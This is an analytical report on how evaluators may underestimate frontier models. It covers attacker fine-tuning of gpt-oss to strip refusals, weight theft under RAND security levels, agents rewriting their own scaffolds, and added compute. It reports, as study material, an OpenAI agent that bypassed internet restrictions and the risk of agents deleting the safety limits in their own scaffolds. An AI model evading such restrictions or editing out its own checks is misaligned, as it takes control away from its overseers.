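Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argued in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a determined attacker would retrain an open-weight model before using it, so they made malicious versions of the larger gpt-oss model and tested those. Developers of open-weight models had previously mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

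OpenAI's team assumed an attacker who was highly skilled in reinforcement learning, could collect training data in a dangerous field, and had a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not have trained a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. These assumptions make sense for a worst case. OpenAI could not choose who would download the model, so a test with a weak attacker would have shown little about what the strongest ones could do. An attacker able to build an equivalent model alone would gain little from the release. To simulate the assumed attacker, the team used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods.

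The team first trained the model until it almost never refused requests, which did not harm its general ability. The team then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and expert data, and another for cybersecurity, on 264 hacking exercises. The team compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's own o3, whose weights are private. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, the threshold at which its policy treats a model as significantly increasing existing risks of severe harm.

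In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests, which the team ran with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than the DeepSeek model with browsing. One test asked for long written answers about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the approximate level of human experts. The retrained model was still much worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, although the team had built extra training data for that weakness.

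Training for cybersecurity had much less effect. The score on professional-level hacking exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. No model succeeded on the simulated networks without hints. Neither training on successful examples nor having the model choose among several possible next steps raised scores by more than four percentage points.

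Repeated attempts looked more promising, but the team estimated from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set at least once. Wallace and colleagues thought that so many tries would deter attackers who had to stay hidden on a live system, but might be feasible for well-resourced ones working in private. AI research resembles the second case, because a thief can run failed experiments on their own machines without alerting anyone. The thief would still need enough chips to run all the attempts and some way to recognise the one that worked.

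OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). This conclusion helped OpenAI decide to release the weights.

Most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and from better use of the browser, so a developer that tests a helpful-only model with good tools has already counted most of it. In cybersecurity, the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools or giving up too soon. gpt-oss had already had extensive training in these general skills, so more practice at hacking added little. Both results suggest that if a developer has trained its model hard and tests it properly, even a skilled attacker may elicit little more than the developer did.

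It is uncertain how far this extends. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They had some evidence that restoring those texts wouldn't bring a quick gain, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model that OpenAI had trained without cutting the biological data in the same way. The people playing the attacker also worked for OpenAI, so they shared its habits as well as its skill, and a rival laboratory might try something that hadn't occurred to them.

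A larger gap in the study is that it did not test AI self-improvement, which OpenAI's policy also covers. The team considered gpt-oss far from High in this area and thought a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to change that. This judgement was reasonable for gpt-oss in 2025, but it would be hard to defend for the models that METR thinks may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI research. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent worst-case test of a model's research ability, and such a test would be more useful for setting the danger threshold than another one in biology.

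### How security decides which thieves count

OpenAI's model card says that developers should test "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". For a model with private weights, the reasonable range depends on who could steal them. The American research organisation RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation and matched each class with a security level.

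| Attacker class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical actors | Security level that should stop most attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; also insiders | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | SL3 |
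| OC4 | A hundred specialists, a year, with state support | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | A thousand specialists, several years, with state infrastructure | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their highest priorities | SL5 |

OC stands for operational capacity and SL for security level. Each security level builds on the one before it. At SL2, a company follows ordinary industry best practices throughout. At SL3, it sharply restricts which people and programs can reach the weights, because an attacker may already be on the staff. SL4 requires special hardware and a limit on how fast data can leave the system. At SL5, the company keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for those it needs to serve customers.

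A developer can use these levels to decide which thieves its danger threshold has to cover. If its security is at SL3, it can mostly disregard hobbyists and criminal gangs as potential thieves, but it has to count intelligence agencies. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that the leading companies are broadly at SL3, though this estimate is unofficial and hard for outsiders to check.

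SL5 may take a long time to reach. In 2024, RAND called it "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to get there. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, has since proposed a national programme to achieve it. A first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* now exists, but systems that meet its requirements still have to be built.

A security level also doesn't guarantee protection, because it is meant to stop only most operations of a given class. According to RAND, the top cyber-capable nations can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If each attempt against a company had a 2% chance of success, ten independent attempts would have about an 18% chance of at least one success. RAND's experts also disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought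 no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

The attacker classes may also shift. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources increasingly capable. A criminal group with a good hacking model might then manage what used to take an intelligence agency, and a company could become less secure without changing anything.

In RAND's analysis, much of the difficulty of securing a model's weights comes from having to serve customers over the internet. A company that uses a model only for its own alignment research can keep it on a more isolated network. But some alignment researchers need to retrain the model or study its weights, which is riskier than sending it requests, so how much security the company gains by keeping the model private depends on what its researchers do with it.

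### What a thief of a research model still needs

Stealing a model's weights saves the thief the cost of training it. RAND quotes estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND says the thief then needs only two things to misuse the model, which are enough compute to run it and its architecture, meaning its structure before training. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

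Running the model can be cheap on a small scale. RAND put the cost in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, an agent writing 50 tokens a second around the clock would cost about $22 a day. A hundred such agents would cost about $790,000 a year, which a criminal group able to spend $1 million on the theft might just afford. Ten thousand would cost about $79 million a year. These figures are very rough because newer models have different prices and having agents read long records of their work adds to the cost.

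The difference in scale matters more for AI research than for some other dangers. One copy of a model might be enough to advise somebody on making a biological weapon. But a thief would probably need hundreds or thousands of copies to speed up a whole research programme, plus more chips to run the experiments those copies design. So a model has to be more capable to be dangerous in the hands of a thief with few chips than one with many, even if both get the same performance from each copy.

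Large fleets of chips are also hard to hide. NTIA says that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects whether legal measures such as take-down requests can control them. A thief who rents chips runs the risk that the provider will discover the model and shut it down, but a state with its own data centres avoids that risk.

A thief who wants to improve the model also needs data. To train gpt-oss for biology, OpenAI's staff combined public and internal datasets with synthetic data, and they noted that this took more expertise than a novice would probably have. Training a model to do better research would require a large collection of research tasks with a reliable way to grade the results. A rival laboratory may already have such a collection, but a criminal gang almost certainly doesn't.

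Know-how also matters. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats the techniques behind AI progress as a separate thing to protect. A thief could learn some of these techniques from the weights, but not all. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest how much performance a user could lose by not knowing how a model works best. At maximum reasoning effort, a thief with only the standard harness would have got about two-thirds of the score that OpenAI got with its own methods, so the thief's elicitation gap on this test would have been about 0.64.

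A developer shouldn't rely on this ignorance, however, because a thief capable of taking the weights could probably also learn a good deal about using them. Know-how is harder to guard than weights. A leading model's weights may take up terabytes on a few servers, while someone can pass on a useful technique in a short conversation. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were most worried about people, including employees who accidentally reveal things in casual talk or at conferences. They also thought that even the weakest class of attacker could exploit some routes, such as exposed passwords and former staff. In 2023, a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system.

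Finally, the thief needs time, and usually has more of it than an evaluator because no release date forces it to stop. But a stolen model loses commercial value as better ones appear, so a rival that takes two years to master it may end up with less than it could get by then from a published model. This is less reassuring about catastrophe, because a model capable of causing one doesn't become less capable with age.

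### Whether a thief would get more from the model than its developer

A state with its own AI programme could plausibly be better at elicitation than the developer's evaluators. It could assign a large team to one stolen model for a year. It could fine-tune the model on the tasks it cares about, a step that developers' tests have mostly left out, and combine the stolen model with its own models and with methods from other companies. It wouldn't have to worry about harmful outputs or serving customers on the same chips.

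Such a state only needs to get more from the model than the developer's evaluators did, and they may have had only a few weeks. It can do that without being better at AI than OpenAI or Anthropic. When METR's access to o1-preview ended, small changes to the scaffold were still producing large improvements. Any competent laboratory that continued that work would have beaten METR's score.

The reply is that most thieves would elicit less from the model than the developer could. They have fewer chips, less data and less experience with the model, so their elicitation gap may be below one. Just Security, a website on law and national security, makes a similar point about laboratories that copy a model through its outputs. Their gain is hard to measure from outside but probably depends on their own ability. The gpt-oss study also supports the reply. A team with OpenAI's own training methods and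 a large budget made the model only slightly better at hacking, and a less skilled attacker would presumably have managed even less.

I think this is right about most people who would like to steal a model, but less so about those who succeed. A company at SL3 should usually stop the hobbyists and gangs, who would elicit the least from the weights. Successful thieves will more often be states, some of which have strong AI programmes.

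Attackers who are good at stealing a model are not always good at eliciting its capabilities, though. RAND cites estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, but a country could spend that much on hackers and still lack the researchers or data centres to make good use of a stolen model. A disgruntled member of the research team, by contrast, may know the model as well as anyone but have nowhere to run it.

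A gang that stole the weights could sell them to a state, and anyone who had them could publish them. According to RAND, one leading model had already leaked irreversibly in this way by 2024, and perhaps a second had too. After a leak, the relevant elicitation effort is that of everyone who downloads the model. That would include the machine-learning research community, and Josh Clymer doubted that any developer could find a stand-in for that whole community.

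The evidence therefore suggests that the gap depends on who steals the weights. A gap below one seems likely for criminals working alone. For a state with a serious AI programme, I expect a gap above one whenever the developer's tests were short or left out task-specific fine-tuning. The gpt-oss study gives some reason to think that thorough tests could bring that gap down close to one. But no one has measured the gap for AI research, and a developer cannot test how skilled a state's laboratory is.

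### Whether chips or researchers limit AI research

The danger of a stolen research model also depends on what limits the thief's own programme. The model supplies research labour, so a thief with plenty of chips but too few good researchers gains what it lacks. If the thief is short of chips, the model will mostly produce ideas for experiments that the thief lacks the chips to run, and running the model will use up some of the chips it has.

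A simple formula from economics shows how much turns on this. Suppose that research output is proportional to

C^a × L^(1−a)

where C is the compute available for experiments, L is the amount of research labour, and a, between 0 and 1, measures how much compute matters. Take a thief with a tenth of the developer's chips for experiments, whose stolen agents give it ten times the labour that the developer had before it used AI. If a is 0.3, the thief's research runs about 2.5 times as fast as the developer's did. If a is 0.7, it runs only about 0.4 times as fast. Even this formula may be too generous to the thief, because it assumes that more labour always helps. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of compute and nobody can find a cheaper one, extra researchers add nothing once the chips are busy.

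The most relevant evidence is METR's estimate that AI caused most of the recent acceleration in benchmark scores at Anthropic. If compute were the only limit on research, adding AI labour should not have had this effect, so labour seems to have been part of the limit, at least at a company with many chips. The estimate doesn't show whether the same agents would help as much at a laboratory with a tenth of the compute. I expect they would help less.

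There is also some evidence that compute, or something else, is holding research back. In July, Anthropic had not seen a sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI, though its staff were using highly capable models every day. This might be because experiments are slow, or because the models still do parts of research badly, such as choosing which questions to pursue. The difference matters for a thief, because better models would remove the second limit but not the first.

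Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. That is equivalent to having nearly three times as much compute each year, so a rival that stole a year's worth of these improvements could make up for having only about a third of the developer's chips. But researchers had to run experiments to find the improvements, so the trend doesn't show how much of the progress came from people and how much from compute. It is better evidence for the value of stealing known techniques than for what a thousand new research agents would discover.

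This uncertainty matters less for a state with about as many chips as the developer. In the formula, ten times the labour would make its research about five times as fast if a is 0.3 and twice as fast if a is 0.7, and even a doubling would be a serious gain. The hardest thief to judge is a skilled laboratory with few chips, which might get a great deal from each copy of the model but be unable to run enough copies or experiments to make use of it.

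## A deployed agent that builds its own tools

A developer's own agent can also get more out of a model than the evaluators did, without stealing or retraining the model. Even with the same weights, an agent's performance depends on its scaffold, which determines what the model sees and what happens to its output. An agent that can edit files can change much of its own scaffold. It can write a script for a step it keeps getting wrong, save notes on what worked, and rewrite the instructions it reads at the start of each task. If these files carry over between tasks, the agent may start its hundredth task with tools that no evaluator has tested.

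A small change to a scaffold can greatly raise a model's score. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol answer questions from a large collection of documents, using a very plain scaffold. Some searches returned far more text than the model could take in, and 65 runs crashed. After similar failures on other tasks, Sol had edited the scaffold to cut long output short. With that version, it correctly answered 57 of the 65 questions whose runs had crashed, and its score on the test rose from 34% to 90%.

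### One round of the cycle

Xu's experiment resembles what a deployed agent could do, because the same model uses the same scaffold both to do the tasks and to rewrite the scaffold. The starting scaffold was 49 lines of code that did little more than let the model run commands.

In each round, the agent works through 60 new tasks from five tests, which range from programming to customer service for a bank. The software records every command, result and score. In a fresh session, the agent then receives these records, the scaffold's source code, its own notes from earlier rounds and a short request to improve the scaffold. Nobody tells it which records to read or what to change. It looks for the causes of its failures, edits the code, and notes which earlier changes worked, which of its judgements were wrong and what to try next. An outside program checks that the new version runs and doesn't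 add too many lines. If the new version passes, the agent uses it for the next 60 tasks and for the next rewrite.

In the first round, Sol shortened long outputs and trimmed the conversation when it grew too long. In the second, it added a check that it had delivered its work before ending a task. In the third, it turned this check into an independent review, in which the model looks at the result in a new conversation. Sol explained in its notes that a model rechecking its work with the whole history in view tends to repeat its original reasoning. By the fifth round, the scaffold had grown to 430 lines.

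A deployed agent wouldn't usually receive batches of scored tasks, but it could learn from error messages, test results and comments from colleagues. It also wouldn't have to wait until the end of a batch to make changes.

### Experiments on self-improving scaffolds

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with an agent that had two tools, one to run commands and one to view and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, their system picked an agent from an archive. That agent read the logs of its test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The system then tested the new version on programming tasks. It kept every version that could still edit code, including poor ones, because later improvements might build on them.

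On a subset of SWE-bench Verified, the success rate with Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 20% to 50% in a run that took about two weeks. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score with OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain measured on the smaller set therefore seems too high.

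Much of the improvement carried over to other tasks and models. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. Transfer in the other direction was weaker: the agent developed on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 24.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, scored 19.0% with the original scaffold, no better than the older model, but 59.5% with the scaffold developed on SWE-bench. A developer may therefore underestimate a new model if it tests the model without the tools its previous one built.

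These gains are large partly because the starting scaffold was deliberately simple. The final SWE-bench agent was about as good as the best openly available agent designed by people, and worse than the best private ones. A developer's evaluators would start with a much better scaffold, so the gains an agent can add to good human engineering are more relevant to the danger threshold than the gains reported here.

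Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, made this comparison with its own product. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 99 attempted rewrites over eight days. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the changes, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash ran each new version on AI research tasks. Every version could spend the same amount of money per task, so none could score higher by using more compute.

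Seven rewrites improved the agent, raising its grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's human-built agent, which took two years to develop, scored 0.749. The final version also matched or beat the human-built one on four outside tests, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike anything in the selection tasks. However, Weco has an interest in a good result, and two repeat runs produced only two and four improvements.

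In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also let agents rewrite the procedure they used to improve themselves. While learning to judge research papers and design rewards for training simulated robots, the agents developed a lasting memory and a record of which changes had helped. The team then gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, the agents had produced graders that scored 0.63, while graders from agents without this experience still scored zero.

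The original agent scored zero because it gave answers in the wrong format, so that score is a little misleading. The head start also faded. After 200 rounds in which both groups could keep improving their procedure, they scored 0.64 and 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the team started from a strong human-built grader instead, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) were more sceptical in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They pointed out that earlier studies often improved a scaffold and measured it on the same tasks, and didn't check whether making more attempts would have worked as well. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they set aside 34 tasks for the final measurement. Averaged over three models, the evolved scaffold scored 63.2%, the same as the original.

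The results were very different on unfamiliar games. On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, the team started with a well-engineered scaffold and let agents change it as they played, with a limit of 2,000 actions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with the fixed scaffold, 59.3 when it could build up a memory, and 77.5 when it could also write tools and other additions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra went from 21.1 to 38.2, and on one game its score rose from 11.8 to 100. The agents wrote programs to explore and keep track of each game.

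The table compares each improved scaffold with a good human-built one. The ratio is a rough measure of the elicitation gap on that test.

| Experiment | Human-built scaffold | Agent-improved scaffold | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srikanth and colleagues: AI research tasks | 0.749 | 0.778 | 1.04 |
| Xu: new tasks from the five original tests, GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6 | 60.6 | 1.02 |
| Xu: five other tests, GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.2 | 70.9 | 1.00 |
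| Zhang and colleagues (2026): mathematics grading | 56.1 | 60.1 | 1.07 |
| Wang and colleagues: long strategy and simulation games, Opus 4.8 | 48.3 | 54.7 | 1.13 |
| Wang and colleagues: ARC-AGI-3, Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 77.5 | 1.79 |
| Wang and colleagues: ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 38.2 | 1.81 |

On familiar kinds of work, agents mostly matched good engineers or slightly surpassed them. The large gains came on games that neither the engineers nor the models had prepared for. The agents fitted their tools to each game, so there is no reason to expect the same tools to help elsewhere. This would be a weakness in a general-purpose scaffold, but a deployed agent that builds tools for its current job only needs them to work on that job.

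### Why research is the hardest case

Rewriting its own scaffold is ordinary work for an AI research agent, though it would be odd for an agent that answers customers' emails. One of the three kinds of task in Weco's experiment was to improve an agent's prompts, memory and feedback loops, and another was to train models. A developer that automates AI research will give its agents many tasks like these. The agents can then use the results themselves, so their daily work is also elicitation, even though nobody records it as a test.

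*SIA* (2026) describes a system that improves its scaffold until the gains level off and then updates the model's weights. A research agent could do the same if it had permission to fine-tune a copy of its own model for a specific task. The developer could insist on testing every retrained copy before anyone uses it, but testing every script and note would be much harder because an agent may write many of them in a day.

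Restricting the agent to alignment research doesn't remove the problem. Alignment research includes elicitation, because people want to know how to get full effort from a model that may be holding back. An agent working on elicitation is looking for better methods than the evaluators have. If it finds one, the developer's latest danger tests are out of date.

Self-made tools may also help capabilities research more than conceptual alignment research, because capabilities research has clearer metrics. Wang and colleagues found that when agents on Terminal-Bench had no tests to show whether their work was correct, rewriting the scaffold lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%.

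Research agents also need wide permission to change code. Xu warns that an agent could remove safety restrictions written into its own scaffold, and kept the experiment's safeguards where the agent couldn't edit them. This is harder to do in a company where agents help build the software that runs other agents.

### Supplying the tools in advance

Evaluators could supply the tools that the agent would otherwise build. If the model already has good search, a memory and a review step during the test, its own improvements should add little. Most of the results in the table support this. After five rounds of rewriting, Sol's scaffold performed only about as well as Codex, the coding scaffold that OpenAI's engineers built. Evaluators can also let a model improve its own scaffold for a week before the test, or copy a deployed agent's scripts and notes into the next test.

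Evaluators may be able to anticipate better tools with less effort by giving a model repeated attempts. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, asked whether an improved scaffold lets a model solve new tasks or just makes it succeed more often on tasks it could already solve. They tested the smaller gpt-oss model on predicting criminal charges. A better scaffold raised the model's score by 25 percentage points when it had one attempt per task, but by only 3 points when it had 64 attempts and needed to succeed once. An evaluator who allowed 64 attempts with the plain scaffold would have seen most of what the better one made possible. This works only if the evaluator can recognise a correct answer, which is easier for criminal charges than for research ideas.

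The main reply to the objection is that evaluators can't supply a tool that nobody has thought of. More attempts don't always make up for a missing tool, as another of Kim and colleagues' examples shows. One question depended on who had produced the film *Blow Out*, and the model had to find the answer in two searches. With the original scaffold, the second search repeated the question, and the model failed in all 128 attempts. With the improved one, the model used what it had learned from the first search to write the second, and answered correctly 122 times. Any evaluator who noticed the problem could have made this change, but someone who saw 128 failures might easily have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

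An agent may also get help from outside its scaffold. During a training run, an OpenAI agent consulted a public chatbot despite the company's internet restrictions, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026).

### Whether the gains run out

If self-made tools stopped helping after a few rounds, evaluators could run those rounds themselves and wouldn't need to predict much. In the 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the gains soon tapered off when the original agent did all the rewriting, but continued for longer when improved agents did it.

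Weco's improvements came at attempts 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. An evaluator who stopped after ten attempts would have found only two of the seven. But the eight-day run raised the grade by only about 11%, so the later tools can't have added much.

Scaffolds also seem limited in what they can do for a weak model. Kim and colleagues examined 40 scaffolds from one search, all running the small model Qwen3-8B. On easy questions, some matched or beat a model four times the size that used the original scaffold, but none did on hard questions. If dangerous research depends mainly on the hardest steps, a model that is well below the danger level may not reach it with better tools.

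But gains that have levelled off on one kind of work can start again on another. After the first five rounds, Xu gave Sol two more on a new test, in which many of the tasks involved images or video. Sol changed how it viewed images, and its score on those tasks rose by 10.4 points. The same two rounds lowered its average on the five original tests by 2.7 points, partly because a new rule made one category of task impossible to complete. A developer that reran only the old tests would have seen the agent get worse while it was getting better at its current work. Research regularly brings new kinds of work, so it may give an agent more chances to improve than a fixed set of tasks.

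A model can also lower its own performance this way. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker relative of Sol, kept reducing how much of the conversation its scaffold preserved, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Its runs were long because it was losing information it needed, including customers' requests, but it attributed them to repeated useless attempts. Its average score fell from 46.5 to 37.2, an elicitation gap of about 0.8.

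In both model families that Xu tested, the stronger model gained more from rewriting its scaffold. Four models is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because it is difficult to find the cause of a failure and fix it without breaking something else. So a developer can't assume that the gap it measured for one model will hold for the next. The evaluators' head start may shrink as models approach the danger threshold, when the developer most needs an accurate score.

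## A deployed agent that uses spare compute

An agent can do more in deployment than it did in testing if it has more compute, even if it never changes its tools. It may not have to take this compute without permission, because a developer that wants results quickly might give it a large budget and let it start as many other agents as it needs rather than leave chips idle.

### Three uses of test-time compute

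A single copy of the model can work for longer, which lets it reason at greater length and try another approach when it finds that one fails. On very long runs, the scaffold has the model condense the older part of its record.

The agent can also make many separate attempts at the same task and keep the best one. If each attempt has probability p of success, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

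1 − (1 − p)^k

Here 1 − p is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. If p is 5% and k is 50, all fifty attempts fail about 8% of the time, so at least one succeeds about 92% of the time. An evaluator who tried such a task once would probably record a failure, even though an agent with fifty times the compute would probably succeed.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. Attempts by the same model often aren't independent, because they share its blind spots. If a model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, fifty attempts at each task would still solve only 5% of them. Real cases usually lie between this extreme and full independence. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs in which GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 very hard mathematics problems each time.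 The formula predicts that the two runs together would solve about 11 different problems, but they solved 8.

The formula also assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. An agent that produces one correct answer in fifty attempts gains little if it can't tell which one is correct.

Finally, many copies can divide a job among themselves. Some might search the literature while others write code or test ideas, and they can share what they learn. This mostly saves time, but it can also make a large project feasible because no copy has to keep track of all of it. The gain depends on how easily the job divides. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, even a million copies can't finish more than ten times as fast as one.

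### How scores rise with the token budget

The best measurements come from cybersecurity, where UK AISI has tested models with much higher token limits than evaluators normally allow. Its earlier tests stopped each attempt after 2.5 million tokens. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the limit to 50 million increases the best models' time horizon at an 80% success rate from roughly 2 hours to 14. If a developer tested an agent with the lower limit and deployed it with the higher one, the elicitation gap on this measure would be about a factor of seven.

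That is far larger than most of the gaps from self-made tools, though the comparison is loose because those were ratios of test scores and this is a ratio of task lengths. The 14-hour figure is also uncertain. UK AISI has said that some recent models are at the limit of what these tasks can measure, and that without the 2.5-million cap, success rates are too high for it to calculate a horizon. It kept the cap to compare models, which makes sense for tracking progress, but a score under the cap is a poor guide to what a well-funded agent could do.

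A fixed token budget affects the longest tasks most. Across cybersecurity and software tasks, the minimum number of tokens agents needed grew with the time a skilled human would take. As a rough guide, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. One of UK AISI's simulated networks, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into fully, and no model did so with fewer than 30 million tokens. Research projects often last weeks, so a test with a modest token budget may stop an agent long before it could finish one.

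Larger token budgets are not especially expensive. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes a study with the security company Irregular, reports an average cost of about $10 per attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, and a maximum below $60. The expense comes from running many tasks several times each. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. On two simulated networks, UK AISI also found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model.

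Other fields vary widely. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five sets of tasks and compared the compute budgets typical of published tests with much larger ones.

| Tasks | Typical budget per attempt (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
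| Humanity's Last Exam: hard academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench: command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench: medical conversations (gain in the test's own points) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

A larger budget helped little on the two sets of programming tasks, partly because their usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. The mathematics result is shaky because it rests on 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

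McFadyen and colleagues also divided the same total budget among ten shorter attempts. This raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. Newer models generally gained less from the split, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. The repeated-attempts formula may poorly predict what these models can do with extra compute, because they benefit more from working longer.

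Newer models also tend to make better use of a large budget. For models released over the past year, UK AISI found that the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Capped scores may therefore fall further short with each new model, and their trend would then understate progress too.

There is less evidence about the judgement that research requires. *Proof of Time* (2026), a test of how well models judge scientific ideas, reports large improvements for most models when they could exchange more messages with their tools, although OpenAI's GPT models levelled off earlier. The extra messages let a model gather and check more evidence, so they may help less with questions where there is little evidence to find.

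### What Epoch paid for five open problems

Unlike most tests, Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős uses problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026, which makes it closer to research. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 hard and important problems from the hundreds associated with Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. This makes the test very well suited to repeated attempts, because a correct answer is almost impossible to mistake for a wrong one.

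Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a run in which each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, at costs of $218 and $247, and four other models solved none. Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run.

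Astra's success rate varied widely between problems. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that it solved one problem in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two attempts out of four, and each of two more in one attempt out of three. On 56 other problems, 172 attempts produced nothing. Overall, about 7% of these attempts succeeded. If every problem had offered the same 7% chance, the formula would predict about a dozen solved problems instead of five. This comparison is rough because Epoch didn't try every problem equally often or in the same way, but it suggests that most of the remaining problems were much harder for Astra than the average implies.

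OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software charged the model at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. As a result, the attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually spent between $545 and $572. In that run Astra also disproved a conjecture that Erdős dated to 1931, but Epoch left the disproof out of the score because it had cost $405. The run yields two solutions with a limit of $300 and three with a limit of about $550. An evaluator who kept strictly to the lower limit would have had no sign that a third solution was so close.

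Letting the agent delegate seems to have mattered less. Epoch's agent could hand work to helpers and keep a lasting memory, but Adamczewski and Bloom note that a similar setup made no difference to accuracy in earlier tests on other open conjectures. They included these features because future models might use them better.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month. OpenAI had used a different, unreleased model, so the increase doesn't show what Astra could have done with more compute.

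### From a test budget to a company's agents

Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development reports about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform. If each wrote 50 tokens a second, together they would reach UK AISI's limit for a whole attempt, 50 million tokens, in about half a minute. In practice they would reach it sooner, because the limit also counts the text that a model reads.

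Even a small part of such a fleet would be large by the standards of a test. One per cent is 300 agents, which in three days could work as many hours as 300 of Epoch's full-length attempts. Epoch completed only about 200 attempts with Astra on the Erdős problems.

The 30,000 agents are busy with other work, however, so the figure doesn't show how much capacity is spare, or that one agent could direct the others. It is better evidence of how much computing a developer is willing to use for its own work. Evaluators have to justify fifty attempts at a danger test because those attempts use chips that researchers want, whereas a research agent that makes fifty attempts at an experiment is using the chips for their intended purpose.

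### The Hugging Face incident

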